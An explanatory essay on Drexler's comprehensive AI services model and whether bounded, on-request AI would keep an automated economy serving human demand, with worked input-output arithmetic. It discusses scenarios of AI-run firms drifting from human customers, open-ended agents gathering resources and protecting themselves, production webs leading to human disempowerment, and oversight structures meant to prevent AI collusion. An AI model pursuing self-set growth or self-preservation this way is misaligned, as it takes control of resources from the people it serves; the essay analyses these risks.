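# Bounded AI Services and Whether They Keep an Automated Economy Serving Human Demand

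## Two pictures of an automated economy

A bounded AI service is an AI system that does a limited task for someone who asks, with limited resources and in limited time, and then stops. The engineer Eric Drexler modeled advanced AI as a growing collection of AI services like these, including the service of building new ones, that together provide general capability. He called this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Several writers have warned of a future in which firms run by AI trade mainly with one another, so that production keeps growing while less and less of it has to do with what people want. AI that acts only on request might prevent this by tying production to the people who ask. The outcome would depend on how requests, firms and markets work, and only partly on the design of the AI.

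The main texts appeared between 2016 and 2025. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander sketched the self-contained economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler collected essays he had circulated since December 2016. Andrew Critch told the story of a "production web" of automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) and credited Alexander with the earlier idea. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state.

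### One order and the demand behind it

When a household orders a kitchen table from a manufacturer, the household is the requester, the party that asks for a task and accepts the result. A firm, a public institution or an AI system can also be a requester. Software has begun to fill this role. Takshashila Institution's *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (2026) describes the x402 payment protocol, designed to let AI agents pay for data and other digital services without a human approving each transaction.

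The household wants the table for its own use, so the purchase is part of final demand. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) lists the components of final demand in its definition of *Final uses*: household consumption, private fixed investment, changes in inventories, exports and imports, and government consumption and investment. The manufacturer wants oak, screws, varnish and electricity only to make tables, which economists call derived demand. Demand for AI usually counts as derived demand too. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), who define AI agents as autonomous software acting on behalf of human principals, treat demand for these agents as derived.

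Household demand creates derived demand up the supply chain. If people stop buying tables, the manufacturer stops ordering oak, and the sawmill has less reason to buy logs. Investment is the awkward entry in the BEA's list. When the manufacturer buys a new saw, the national accounts record it as final demand, even though the manufacturer buys it to make the tables that households want.

### The economy that supplies itself

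Alexander's own example is a maker of batteries for electric cars. At first, everyone involved has a human purpose: the inventor believes in technology, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother who owns one of the cars drives her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots, the chief executive with a business-running AI, and the shareholders with an algorithm-controlled venture fund. Finally, Alexander removes the mother, and the batteries power trucks that haul raw materials for other firms. An economy of such firms could dig mines, build factories and show every sign of growth that economists look for today, with no purpose outside itself.

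The table manufacturer could go the same way. In the first year under AI management, the household might notice only that its table came sooner and cost less. But the AI in charge is an autonomous agent, meaning that it pursues an open-ended goal over time, in this case higher output, and chooses its own next tasks. After it delivers the table, it looks for the best use of the proceeds. Automated warehouses order racking by the thousand, sign contracts in seconds and never return goods over their colour. So the firm starts making racking and buys more robots. The robots need steel, the steelmakers need warehouses, and the warehouses need racking. Some years later, tables make up one per cent of sales, and the firm stops making them.

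In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells Critch's production web for general readers, automated companies cluster together because they can deal with each other at machine speed. Alexander reduces the loop to two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. The two could expand indefinitely without any other customers.

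Alexander also gives a reason to doubt that companies would form a closed loop, selling only to one another. The first companies had to sell to humans, the next could sell to those companies, and so on. Nobody has a use for a closed loop, so nobody would pay to set one up, though one could form by accident. Ownership works similarly. Companies may own companies that own other companies, but Alexander expects the ultimate shareholders to be human.

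This is a good argument about how firms start, but a weaker one about what they do afterwards, since the table manufacturer also began with human customers and drifted away from them through a series of profitable steps. Alexander partly concedes that this could happen. If a hundred layers of firms separate a raw-material producer from any human, and each layer's aims differ slightly from those of the layer below, the hundredth could be far from serving human needs. He mentions a proposal to build floating platforms midway between New York and London so that traders could exploit light-speed delays between the two markets, and admits that he cannot tell whose needs they would serve. He also does not offer the ascended economy as a forecast, because he expects superintelligence to arrive too abruptly for a whole economy to grow up around it.

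### The economy that works to order

In Drexler's model, an AI service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In a 2018 conference talk published by Effective Altruism (2018), he described AI systems as doing something that someone supposedly wants, within limits of time and resources. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* page contrasts such a service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

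The limits apply to the task and don't restrict how intelligent the system can be. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text. A translator that knew a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology would do better work but, in Drexler's view, would have no more reason than a poor translator to make plans of its own.

In the second picture, the household orders the same table from bounded services. It asks a design service for something that seats six in a narrow kitchen. The service returns a few drawings and finishes, and the household picks one. A purchasing service buys the oak by a given date and within a given sum, another service runs the saws for forty minutes, and another plans the delivery. Once the household accepts the table, no task is left running. Any of these systems might be cleverer than the AI that built the racking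 business, but each task had a requester, a budget and an end, and the oak purchase can be traced back through the requests to the household.

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes a related distinction for companies, which may use AI tools without delegating economically meaningful agency to them. The boundary is blurred in practice. Drexler himself sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that combined services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

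The example also makes the services picture look better than it should, because it stops at one table. After the delivery, the manufacturer has a profit, and someone has to decide what to do with it. If the firm itself requests the next saw, and then the next hall full of saws, it could grow without limit and sell to whoever pays. It could do this with the same saws and software, even if every AI system in the building were a bounded service that finished each job on time and within budget.

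### What decoupling means

Decoupling here means a fall in the share of production that anyone could trace to what people want, whether or not living standards also fall. In environmental economics, the word has long meant economic growth with falling resource use and emissions. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) uses it in that older sense.

National accounts do not report this share. If AI-run firms spent everything they earned on mines and robots, statisticians would count the spending as investment, which is part of final demand, even if households consumed nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how fast such an economy could grow. It uses US input-output tables for 398 sectors, which record what each industry buys from the others, and assumes that robots and AI do all the work but technology is otherwise unchanged. Production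 could double in about a year if all output were reinvested, or in about two years if a moderate share went to consumption. The fastest-growing mix of industries resembles Alexander's economy of steel and mining robots, with machinery rising from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of the economy and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent.

These figures are an upper limit set by physical production, and they don't show who would choose such a path or why. Heavy investment alone does not decouple the economy from human demand. People may go without new tables for a few years to have far more of everything later, in which case the mines still serve their wants. Production stops serving human demand when nobody will ever consume the proceeds, or when people can no longer decide to consume them.

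How much decoupling would hurt people depends on how much the economy grows at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans keep or increase their wealth while their influence on the economy shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Decoupling can be relative or absolute in the same way. If total production is *Y* and the share that traces to human wants is *s*, people receive *sY*. Suppose production grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the human part grows from 90 to 300. The human share falls from 90 to 30 per cent, but people receive more than three times what they did before, so the decoupling is relative. If the human part had instead fallen from 90 to 45, the decoupling would be absolute.

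People become poorer only when *s* falls faster than *Y* grows. With a steady population and production doubling every two years, *s* could shrink by 29 per cent a year without making the average person worse off. Relative decoupling could therefore go far while people still felt prosperous.

Whether relative decoupling would be bad is open to dispute. A household that is three times richer may not care what the rest of the economy makes. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. Relative decoupling may also be unstable. They point out that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and that markets might stop supplying goods for people who do so little of the spending. Averages would hide this for a while, because almost free entertainment would offset unaffordable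 food. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story about how this could end. Robots become the main producers and consumers, stock indices stop tracking human prosperity, and solar panels cover the farmland because they are more profitable than crops.

Decoupling is different from mass unemployment, though the two are easy to confuse. Fortune (2026) discusses a "ghost GDP" scenario from the research firm Citrini, in which AI displaces workers and their wages vanish from the economy. Firms in that scenario are in trouble because they still need human customers, whereas a fully decoupled economy would carry on without them. People without jobs could still steer production as long as dividends or state payments gave them money to spend.

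Even the most extreme inequality leaves production tied to human wants, though only those of very few people. Alexander imagines an economy so large that the only thing left to do for its customers is fetch them glacier water from Pluto. This would be a grotesque use of resources, but it would still serve a human want.

Decoupling also doesn't require an AI that seizes power. In Critch's stories, humanity dies out through ordinary competitive decisions to automate, and no single human or machine is the cause. Decoupling is not quite the same as losing control, either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy" with explosive measured activity and little human control, which it expects if people have no shared means of verifying what AI does. But people could lose control of production while it still served their demand, as when a table is made for a household that has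 no idea how it was made.

### What Drexler was arguing against

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* to address a different concern, the then-dominant image of AI risk as one superintelligent agent that rewrites and improves itself, pursues a goal of its own and outmatches everyone else. He argued that nobody needs to build such an agent, because services could supply the same abilities. He mentions economic disruption among the conventional risks of AI, and refers in a parenthesis to systems built to maximise money as an example of agents that present "particularly difficult problems". He also writes of developing new services "in response to human demand", but he is describing where requests come from, not arguing that they must keep coming from there.

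Drexler writes that gathering resources and securing its own survival would only hinder a bounded service, but that human organisations using such services would naturally pursue both aims. A world that followed his approach could therefore avoid the rogue superintelligence and still end up with the racking manufacturer. Using his model to argue against decoupling requires premises that his report does not defend: that the chain of requests begins with people, that tasks end when they are supposed to, that separate services stay separate, that the market does not favour firms that loosen the limits, and that the wants at the start of the chain are people's own.

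## How bounded AI services are meant to add up to general capability

Drexler argues that a collection of limited AI services can be general as a whole even if no single service is, because some services build new ones whenever a request arrives that no existing service can meet. He counts both people and programs as clients of a service.

### What bounds a service

A machine translation system takes text in one language and returns text in another, which Drexler writes as a function from one string of characters to another, *T*: string → string. Learning can improve the function without changing the type of input or output. His main evidence is Google's translation systems of 2016, which learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. One version handled twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), no more than a single-pair version used,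 and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers inside the system, whatever their language. This suggests that it had learned something about meaning in general, although it could still only translate.

Developers limit a service's resources during training by penalising it for the computing time and memory it uses. Under that pressure, a system tends to lose abilities that its task doesn't require. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. He argues that stronger optimisation makes a bounded service safer, whereas many writers on AI risk had assumed that it makes a system more dangerous. His claim depends on the objective being limited in space, time and scope, and on developers penalising the system for resource use and side effects. To keep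 a system narrow, they can set the resource penalty well above the market price of computing. Under an open-ended objective, such as ever higher profits, the same pressure could have the opposite effect.

The limit on time addresses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide range of goals would give an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own abilities. Even a narrow goal could have this effect. Around 1990, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky remarked in conversation that playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that such reasoning applies to goals that extend into the future, and a system that translates one text at a time has no such goals.

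These limits can hold without a written definition of translation, because the training data, the scoring and the computing budget imply what the task is. This is convenient, since most useful tasks would be very hard to define formally. But it also means the limits depend on choices made by the people who train and deploy the system, who can loosen them.

Translation is an unusually easy case because a reader gets a text and decides what to do with it. A purchasing service for a table manufacturer spends money and signs contracts with sellers who react to what it does, so someone has to limit its actions as well as its output. Drexler thinks a wide range of tasks could follow the pattern of translation, but he leaves open how wide that range is. The answer matters a great deal for an economy, since much of what firms do looks more like purchasing than translation.

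### Building a system and using it

A translation service that never changed would soon fall behind, so something has to improve it. People learn as they work, as when an apprentice cabinetmaker gets better by making tables. Drexler points out that software developers routinely separate learning from working. They train a system, freeze it, and release a version that works without learning further. In principle, a human expert could work this way too. If a drug stopped her from forming long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems, and we would still consider her intelligent.

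Self-driving cars show why developers might prefer the separation. Each car sends its experience to a central development system, which can learn from millions of miles a day, while a car learning alone would have only its own miles. Developers then test the improved version and install it across the fleet. Because the version on the road stays fixed, the tests give them some evidence of what customers will get. The cars don't need to carry the machinery for building AI, and developers can use far more computing power for training than a single car could supply.

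Drexler accepts that a developer can combine learning and action in one system, and claims only that separating them is often more effective. Separating them would have partly helped the manufacturer that slid from tables into warehouse racking. A service trained to design tables would have kept designing them until someone commissioned a replacement, whatever happened in the racking market. But a frozen system with the goal of raising output could still have picked racking over tables, because choosing the next task doesn't require learning a new skill.

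### The service of developing new services

Drexler argues that AI can also take over the tasks involved in building AI systems. If progress in AI makes it possible to automate every human task bit by bit, it will also automate AI research, because the parts of that research not yet automated are human tasks. Each improvement in AI will then speed up the next.

In Drexler's version, this feedback runs through a community of tools, much as it already runs through a community of researchers. One service proposes a network design, another trains it, and another tests it. None of them alters itself, unlike the single self-rewriting machine that earlier writers had pictured. Services that build services also need builders, but Drexler writes that "the implied regress is loopy, not infinite", because other services of the same kind can build them.

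Suppose a household wants a table made from old ship's timber, full of nail holes and broken-off bolts, and no sawing service can handle such wood. A development service interprets the request and asks whether to keep the nail holes or hide them. Other services suggest ways to do the job, train a sawing system on scans of damaged timber, and test it on scrap. After delivery, monitoring services watch for split boards and customer complaints, and the next version takes account of both. Drexler's list of development tasks includes all these steps and begins with modelling human concerns and interpreting human requests.

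He divides this work into basic research and applications, which need different amounts of human attention. He thinks basic research could run very fast with little guidance. It produces algorithms and training methods, which have no direct effect on the world until someone applies them. Developing applications requires people throughout, because an application that doesn't do what people want is a failed product. He expects human developers to shift from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

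The ability to develop new services makes the model comprehensive. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended capacity to develop new capabilities. By this definition, the collection of services can be general despite gaps, as long as it can fill them. The ability to develop new services also lets the collection respond to whoever is asking. Development services built the damaged-timber saw because a household wanted an odd table, but they would have built a better racking machine for an automated warehouse just as readily.

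### Matching tasks to services

With thousands or millions of services, something has to match each task to a suitable service. Drexler starts from the division of labour, which Adam Smith described in pin-making. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. People learn these fields separately because each requires little knowledge of the others and merging the daily work would bring little benefit. Managing the whole plant is another speciality, which overlaps only partly with the fields it coordinates.

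Neural networks sometimes learn to divide labour without anyone assigning the roles. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. These networks all started with the same structure but specialised during training in different aspects of grammar and meaning. The approach allowed systems with up to a thousand times the capacity with little extra computation. Drexler takes this as a sign that the advantages of specialisation don't depend on human limits. But these specialists developed inside one system trained by one developer, so the example doesn't show that a market would keep specialists under separate ownership.

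For the matching itself, he proposes a kind of map on which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the map like a tile, broad services cover larger regions, and a gap between tiles marks a service that nobody has built. Deep learning offers a way to draw such a map, because neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, or lists of numbers, in which similar things get similar numbers. If a task has the vector *q* and a service *i* has the vector *kᵢ*, a common measure of how well they fit is the cosine of the angle between them:

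cos(*q*, *kᵢ*) = (*q* · *kᵢ*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*kᵢ*‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and close to 0 for two random directions in a space with many dimensions. The system calculates the score for each available service and sends the task to the service with the highest score.

A toy example with two dimensions illustrates a gap. Suppose the first number measures how much a task involves cutting wood and the second how much it involves finding hidden metal. The request about the ship's timber has the vector (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary sawing service at (1, 0) scores 0.6 against it, and a metal-detecting service at (0, 1) scores 0.8. Neither is a close fit, so the request falls in a gap between services. Real vectors have tens to thousands of dimensions, and their individual numbers usually have no such clear meaning.

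Requests that no existing service covers go to a second layer of services, which adapt existing systems or train new ones. These handle a much wider range of tasks but respond slowly the first time because they first need data and computing. Drexler places a third layer behind them, made up of full research and development services that are even broader and cost more. An unusual request would therefore cost much more to meet the first time than afterwards.

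Drexler's evidence that matching could work at scale comes from online shopping. One search method could find the hundred nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds on a single processor, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. The search is fast enough, but the vectors might not capture what makes a service suitable, such as how it behaves when a supplier goes bankrupt halfway through the job. Drexler treats the map as two separate proposals, one for picturing general capability and one for doing the matching. He thinks the first would remain useful even if engineers found a better way to do the second.

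### The argument that autonomous agents add little

Section 12 of Drexler's report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", addresses why anyone would build something riskier if services can do all this. The artificial general intelligence (AGI) agents he argues against improve themselves and combine all their abilities in one system. Many people thought such agents almost unavoidable, either because self-improving AI would turn into one by default or because one would be too useful to resist. Drexler thinks automated research by separate services removes the first reason, since AI technology can then improve without any system improving itself. Most of the section deals with the second reason.

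The first premise is that people value AI for the concrete services it delivers, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, caring for a patient or proving a theorem. In practice, they care about how good the service is and how easy it is to get. Drexler grants that scientific curiosity and old ambitions will lead some people to build agents anyway, but he holds that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare do not in themselves require agents. This is an empirical claim about demand, and the report supports it with examples of services that people value but no evidence of what they would pay for autonomy. The owner of a furniture business might well pay extra for a system that decided what to make next. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, lists the circumstances in which people would want agents anyway among the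 questions he says little about.

Drexler's second premise is that no single service needs every competence. A system that designs aircraft doesn't need to write symphonies. Stated this way, the premise is nearly a truism, and it shows only that nobody has to combine all abilities in one system. A combined system might still be cheaper to build or easier to use. Whether it is depends on costs that only experience can reveal, and some critics expect separate services to merge.

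The third premise is that meeting new demands in general requires a general ability to develop new competences. This conceptual point is hard to deny, because if people can ask for anything, they will eventually ask for something that a fixed set of services can't provide.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, that the general ability to develop competences can itself consist of services, with people or programs able to inspect and replace each part. The classic agent would need the same functions, from understanding what a new capability is for to testing whether it works. Building them into a single agent adds no function and makes them harder to check. With separate services, a developer can have three systems produce rival designs and a fourth find the faults in all of them. This premise is also empirical, and Drexler's evidence is that AI research already worked roughly this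 way, with automated tools taking over tasks such as designing networks.

Drexler concludes from these premises that an agent able to do everything would add little to a collection of services able to do everything. This is partly true by definition. He writes that the "C" in CAIS means effectively the same as the "G" in AGI, and he counts stable, task-focused agents among the services. The services therefore already include anything useful that an agent could do, presumably including running a company.

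The definition makes the argument hard to refute but also limits what it can show about an economy. The agent in section 12 modifies itself and contains all its abilities. The AI that took the table manufacturer into warehouse racking doesn't need to do either. It could buy every skill from bounded services, leave its own code unchanged, and only decide what the firm does next. To rule out such an AI, Drexler's argument would also have to assume that a firm gains little by handing over this one decision. He defends a similar claim in a section on strategic decisions, but it doesn't follow from the four premises of section 12.

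### What Drexler concedes

The purchasing service illustrates Drexler's concession that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The service is bounded when it has a week and a thousand dollars to buy oak, but if it has ten years and the firm's entire income, its deadline and budget no longer restrict it much. Each increase in between might look reasonable. Drexler adds that there is no clear boundary between a system that deliberately maximises something and one that reacts in ways shaped by blind selection. Humans descend from much simpler creatures through such selection, which is one reason he warns about unintended agent-like behaviour.

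Drexler also concedes that comprehensive services would make dangerous agents easier to build. A collection of services that can develop any AI system can develop a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals for anyone who asks and isn't stopped. He thinks it likely that such agents "will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". But he argues that powerful services would probably come first, so people would already have highly capable advisers and security systems when they faced these agents.

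Drexler also says that his model is both descriptive and prescriptive. He describes how developers were building AI when he wrote, claims that the same pattern can extend to superhuman abilities, and recommends that developers keep to it because it is safer. He considers it fortunate that the safer approach matches existing practice, since people more readily adopt safety measures that fit what they already do.

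If developers start building something else, the services model fails as a description but can survive as a recommendation, though a recommendation helps only if people follow it. Anyone who hopes that services will keep an economy tied to human demand should therefore be clear about which role they are relying on. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* offers a third reading, at least of his recent work, treating it more as a map of what people could build than as a straight prediction or quite a prescription. On that reading, the model shows that a services economy is possible, but someone would still have to choose it.

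### How language models changed the picture

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but by then a single large language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the report's abstract model fitted reality quite well, because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and written instructions. He concluded that general ability can support a focused role.

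Some of the evidence supported his view. Language models learn from text without having to act in the world, and developers can release them as fixed versions, so learning had remained separate from doing. AI systems were also helping to train other AI systems by generating training data and giving feedback on answers, much as he had expected from the idea of automated development.

He acknowledged that other parts of his argument had weakened. He had argued that a single general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, but he now judged that language models had undercut this claim significantly, though not decisively. General agents now seemed more directly accessible, and he expected people to build them even though services had made them less valuable. He was also far from reassured that a language model has no fixed goals of its own, because it can play a character who does,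 including one who plans to conquer the world.

The change affects what keeps a service within its limits. In 2019 a translation system stayed within its task partly because it had no other abilities. A language model that translates contracts may also be able to negotiate them, and only its assigned role keeps it from doing so. A role is a weaker barrier than a missing skill, because the firm that assigned it can change it in an afternoon by rewriting the instructions. In June 2025 Drexler wrote in *AI Prospects*, his series of essays on the future of AI, that even being a generalist was becoming a specialised role. That may well describe how firms divide up work among general models, but it leaves open whether anyone could stop them from dividing it differently.

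### The 2026 framework

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) draws together 27 essays from the previous two years. It starts from the premise that intelligence is a resource, not an entity. This resource provides "implementation capacity", the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. Drexler expects AI to expand this capacity enormously, and he shifts his focus from single services to the organisation around them.

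He recommends a pattern taken from large human projects. Planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operating units carry out tasks with a defined scope and budget, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. Projects organised this way can send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands the whole project. In the AI version, several models compete to produce plans while others criticise them. People choose among the plans, with AI advisers explaining the trade-offs, and specialised systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded pieces. Safety would depend more on this structure than on the trustworthiness of any component, because the opposing roles given to rivals and critics would make collusion difficult.

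The essay also restates the argument that such systems would lack ambitions of their own because developers train AI to perform tasks, and the model's survival is not part of the training objective. Animals, by contrast, evolved self-preservation because those without it left no descendants. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but argues that such goals result from design choices and do not come automatically with high ability.

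Drexler believes that events have supported his view. He writes that systems made of many components have become dominant, that coordinating them has become central, and that so-called agentic workflows organise task-focused behaviour rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals. For this trend he cites a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research, which observed that the best results increasingly came from compound systems, not only from single models. His other references on this point are his own essays.

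The Berkeley observation supports the claim about components but has little bearing on the claim about goals, which is the one that matters for decoupling. A company with a thousand employees is a compound system, and it can still pursue growth without limit. A team of AI systems could do the same, with one component proposing the next project, another criticising it and a third carrying it out on time and within budget. Drexler's pattern differs because it requires people to choose among the plans. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, highlighted the same point when it presented his view as a reason to think about the institutions needed to direct intelligence.

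### What the model would mean for decoupling

If Drexler is right, a firm can use the most capable AI available without letting it decide what the firm is for. Productivity would then not require decoupling, so a society that wanted production to serve people could insist on it and still have superhuman design, engineering and logistics. If he is wrong, and the best results come only from systems that set their own tasks, every firm would have to choose between staying competitive and keeping control of its purpose.

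The model would also remove AI managers whose goal is higher output, which are one source of growth for its own sake. The push to expand would then have to come from whoever makes the requests.

A third consequence is that production might become easier to trace. Drexler suggests that the services a system calls on could reveal what it is working on, even to someone who can't interpret its internals. For example, a food production system that used services for making neurotoxins might set off an alarm. He proposes this as a safety measure, but similar records could serve an economic purpose. If each service logged who had requested its work, an auditor could in principle trace an order for steel back to the racking it was for, then to the warehouse that needed the racking, and eventually find out whether the chain of orders began with a household.

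The same report also contains a reason for doubt. Drexler notes that the aims Bostrom attributed to a superintelligent agent, such as acquiring resources and improving technology, already arise in the economy as a whole. He calls them tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light without intending to. People keep software that is useful, and AI systems usually acquire resources by offering something of value. Together, these effects resemble a drive to expand, although no part of the system needs to have one.

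Drexler takes this to show that an economy full of AI services need not contain a superintelligence with a will of its own. He is probably right, but the economy could decouple from human demand without one. Competition keeps a service useful to its client, and under Drexler's definition the client can be another program. A service that schedules deliveries between the steelmaker and the mining-robot maker in Alexander's example would pass any test of usefulness its clients could set.

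## How requests tie production to human wants

If a service's client can be another program, an economy serves people only when its services are useful to their clients and the chain of requests leads back to a person.

The main reason to expect this is the order in which requests arise. A bounded service starts nothing by itself, and it asks other services for help only to finish a task it already has. Each such request therefore comes later than the one it serves, so tracing the chain back leads to a first request that served no earlier task, which no bounded service could have made. In the table example, the services that buy the oak, order the logs and book the truck would never have started without the household's order, and they all stop when they have delivered.

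Under this rule, Alexander's two companies, which trade steel for mining robots, would eventually stop trading. The steelmaker may order a robot so that it can fill the robot maker's order for steel, and the robot maker may need that steel to build a robot ordered earlier, but someone ordered that earlier robot for some other reason. Once the services have filled that order, they have nothing left to do. The two companies can keep expanding only if one of them places orders that serve no earlier request, for example because its managers want it to grow.

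### Five conditions

This argument shows that someone or something other than a bounded service made the first request. The conclusion that production serves people requires five further conditions. Neither Drexler nor his critics list these conditions, and the division into five is this reference's own.

1. Each task ends. A service that restocks a warehouse until further notice has a requester, but the requester may have left years ago.
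2. The chain of requests leads back to a person. Firms and institutions also place requests of their own, and some of these may serve nobody's wants.
3. People keep their purchasing power. A household that can't pay for a table sets no saws in motion, however much it wants one.
4. Suppliers that keep their AI bounded survive competition from suppliers that don't.
5. Suppliers don't create the wants they serve. Otherwise every order could lead back to a person and still reveal little about what that person would have wanted.

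If tasks never end, or firms place the first requests for their own growth, production can continue without human customers. If tasks do end and the first requests come from people, but people lose their purchasing power, production either shrinks, because nobody else places orders, or serves the few who still have money. Engineers can do a good deal to make tasks end, but no feature of an AI system can secure people's purchasing power, which depends on wages, ownership and taxes.

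### Tracing AI services back to consumption

*The AI Industrial Explosion* bases its growth estimates on input-output analysis, which can also be used to calculate how much of an industry's work traces to consumption. Suppose an economy makes only consumer goods and AI services, in units of equal value. Each unit of goods takes 0.3 units of services to make, and each unit of services takes 0.4 units of other services. Households want 100 units of goods.

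The goods makers need 30 units of services. Producing those 30 takes another 12, producing the 12 takes another 4.8, and the rounds keep shrinking:

30 + 12 + 4.8 + 1.92 + … = 30 / (1 − 0.4) = 50

Human demand for 100 goods therefore requires 50 units of services. Now suppose firms also want 60 units of services as investment. If *x* is the total output of services and *f* is the investment demand for them, then

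*x* = 30 + 0.4*x* + *f*, so *x* = (30 + *f*) / 0.6

With *f* = 60, output rises to 150. Households still account for 50 units, so only a third of the AI sector's work traces to consumption. Consumption's share would look larger in the national accounts, at 62.5 per cent of the economy, because they would show 100 of consumption and 60 of investment.

The same arithmetic shows why trade between AI firms is poor evidence of decoupling. If AI firms are the ones investing, they sell 30 units to goods makers and 120 to one another, with half of the 120 sold as inputs and half as investment. In an economy with no investment, but where services rely on each other much more heavily and each unit takes 0.8 units of other services, output is also 150 (30 / 0.2), and AI firms sell the same amounts to goods makers and to one another. But in this second economy every unit serves households, through a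 very long supply chain. An auditor couldn't tell the two economies apart from sales totals alone, and would have to know whether each buyer used a service up in filling an order or kept the result to expand its capacity.

Whether production traces back to human requests matters for Critch's production web, in which automated companies deal mostly with each other. Such a web might have lost its human customers, or it might be a complicated supply chain that still makes products people want, such as tables.

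The method assumes fixed recipes, although AI firms would keep changing how they produce things. It assigns output by average proportions without following any actual order. It also can't show what the 60 units of investment are for.

### What investment is for

Investment can serve later consumption, as when a furniture maker buys a design system to make more tables two years later. Another firm might buy the same system to produce more AI services for other expanding firms. The two purchases may be indistinguishable at the time of sale.

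Some investment only maintains current production. Suppose 15 of the 60 units replace equipment that wore out while making the household goods. Households then account for (30 + 15) / 0.6 = 75 units of services, or half the total instead of a third. An estimate of how far the AI sector has decoupled therefore depends heavily on how the analyst classifies investment.

Production can serve people even when little of it reaches households at first. The historian Louis Hyman, in Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026), describes businesses as the big spenders of the 19th century. They invested in railways while ordinary workers had little to spend. Someone tracing American steel in 1880 would have found that much of it went into railways and little into household consumption, but would have been wrong to conclude that it served nobody. Consumption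 caught up in the 20th century largely through rising wages, however, which an automated economy might not provide.

Investment could far outgrow consumption before anyone felt worse off. Suppose people consume 100 units a year and consumption grows by 2 per cent annually, while investment in machines starts at 10 units and grows by 20 per cent.

| Year | Consumption | Machine investment | Consumption as share of total |
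|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 5 | 110 | 25 | 82% |
| 10 | 122 | 62 | 66% |
| 15 | 135 | 154 | 47% |
| 20 | 149 | 383 | 28% |

Investment overtakes consumption when 10 × 1.20ᵗ = 100 × 1.02ᵗ, which gives *t* = ln 10 / ln(1.20/1.02), or about 14 years. By then people consume about a third more than at the start, and annual economic growth has risen from under 4 per cent to about 11 per cent, so households and statisticians would see little cause for alarm.

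These numbers don't prove decoupling either, since the machines may yet produce things for people. But if the investment is for later consumption, consumption growth must eventually speed up. After 14 years, annual investment has multiplied nearly thirteenfold, and consumption is still growing at 2 per cent. The longer this continues, the less likely it is that the investment is for later consumption.

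Financing could also stop the divergence. Investors normally expect a return, which requires customers. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The companies therefore rely more on leases, joint ventures and outside lenders, and repaying the debt depends on uncertain future demand for AI. If customers don't appear, lenders lose money and construction slows. This constraint works as long as the expanding firms need outside money. It would be much weaker if they could pay for their machines by selling to one another.

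### Consumption and AI investment today

Kulveit and colleagues begin their economic argument by putting US consumer spending at around 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and the share paid for labour at around 60 per cent, and they describe both figures as stable. They conclude that the economy still consists mainly of people producing things for other people.

The consumption figure is fairly accurate. According to Marketplace, consumer spending made up 67.6 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) puts it at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion. But the share has been less stable than claimed. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) shows that it was about 60 per cent through the 1960s and rose slowly to 67.9 per cent in 2024.

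The extremes in that series suggest that the consumption share is a poor measure of decoupling. The share peaked at 81.8 per cent in 1932, during the Depression, when people were poor and investment had collapsed. It was lowest in 1944, at 48.4 per cent, when the government rationed consumer goods and factories made weapons. Few people would say that the American economy served human purposes better in 1932 because a larger share of its output went to consumers, or that it had stopped serving them in 1944.

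AI investment is much smaller than consumption but very large by historical standards. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned US buildout would cost an average of 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. The estimate assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, at roughly $41 billion per gigawatt.

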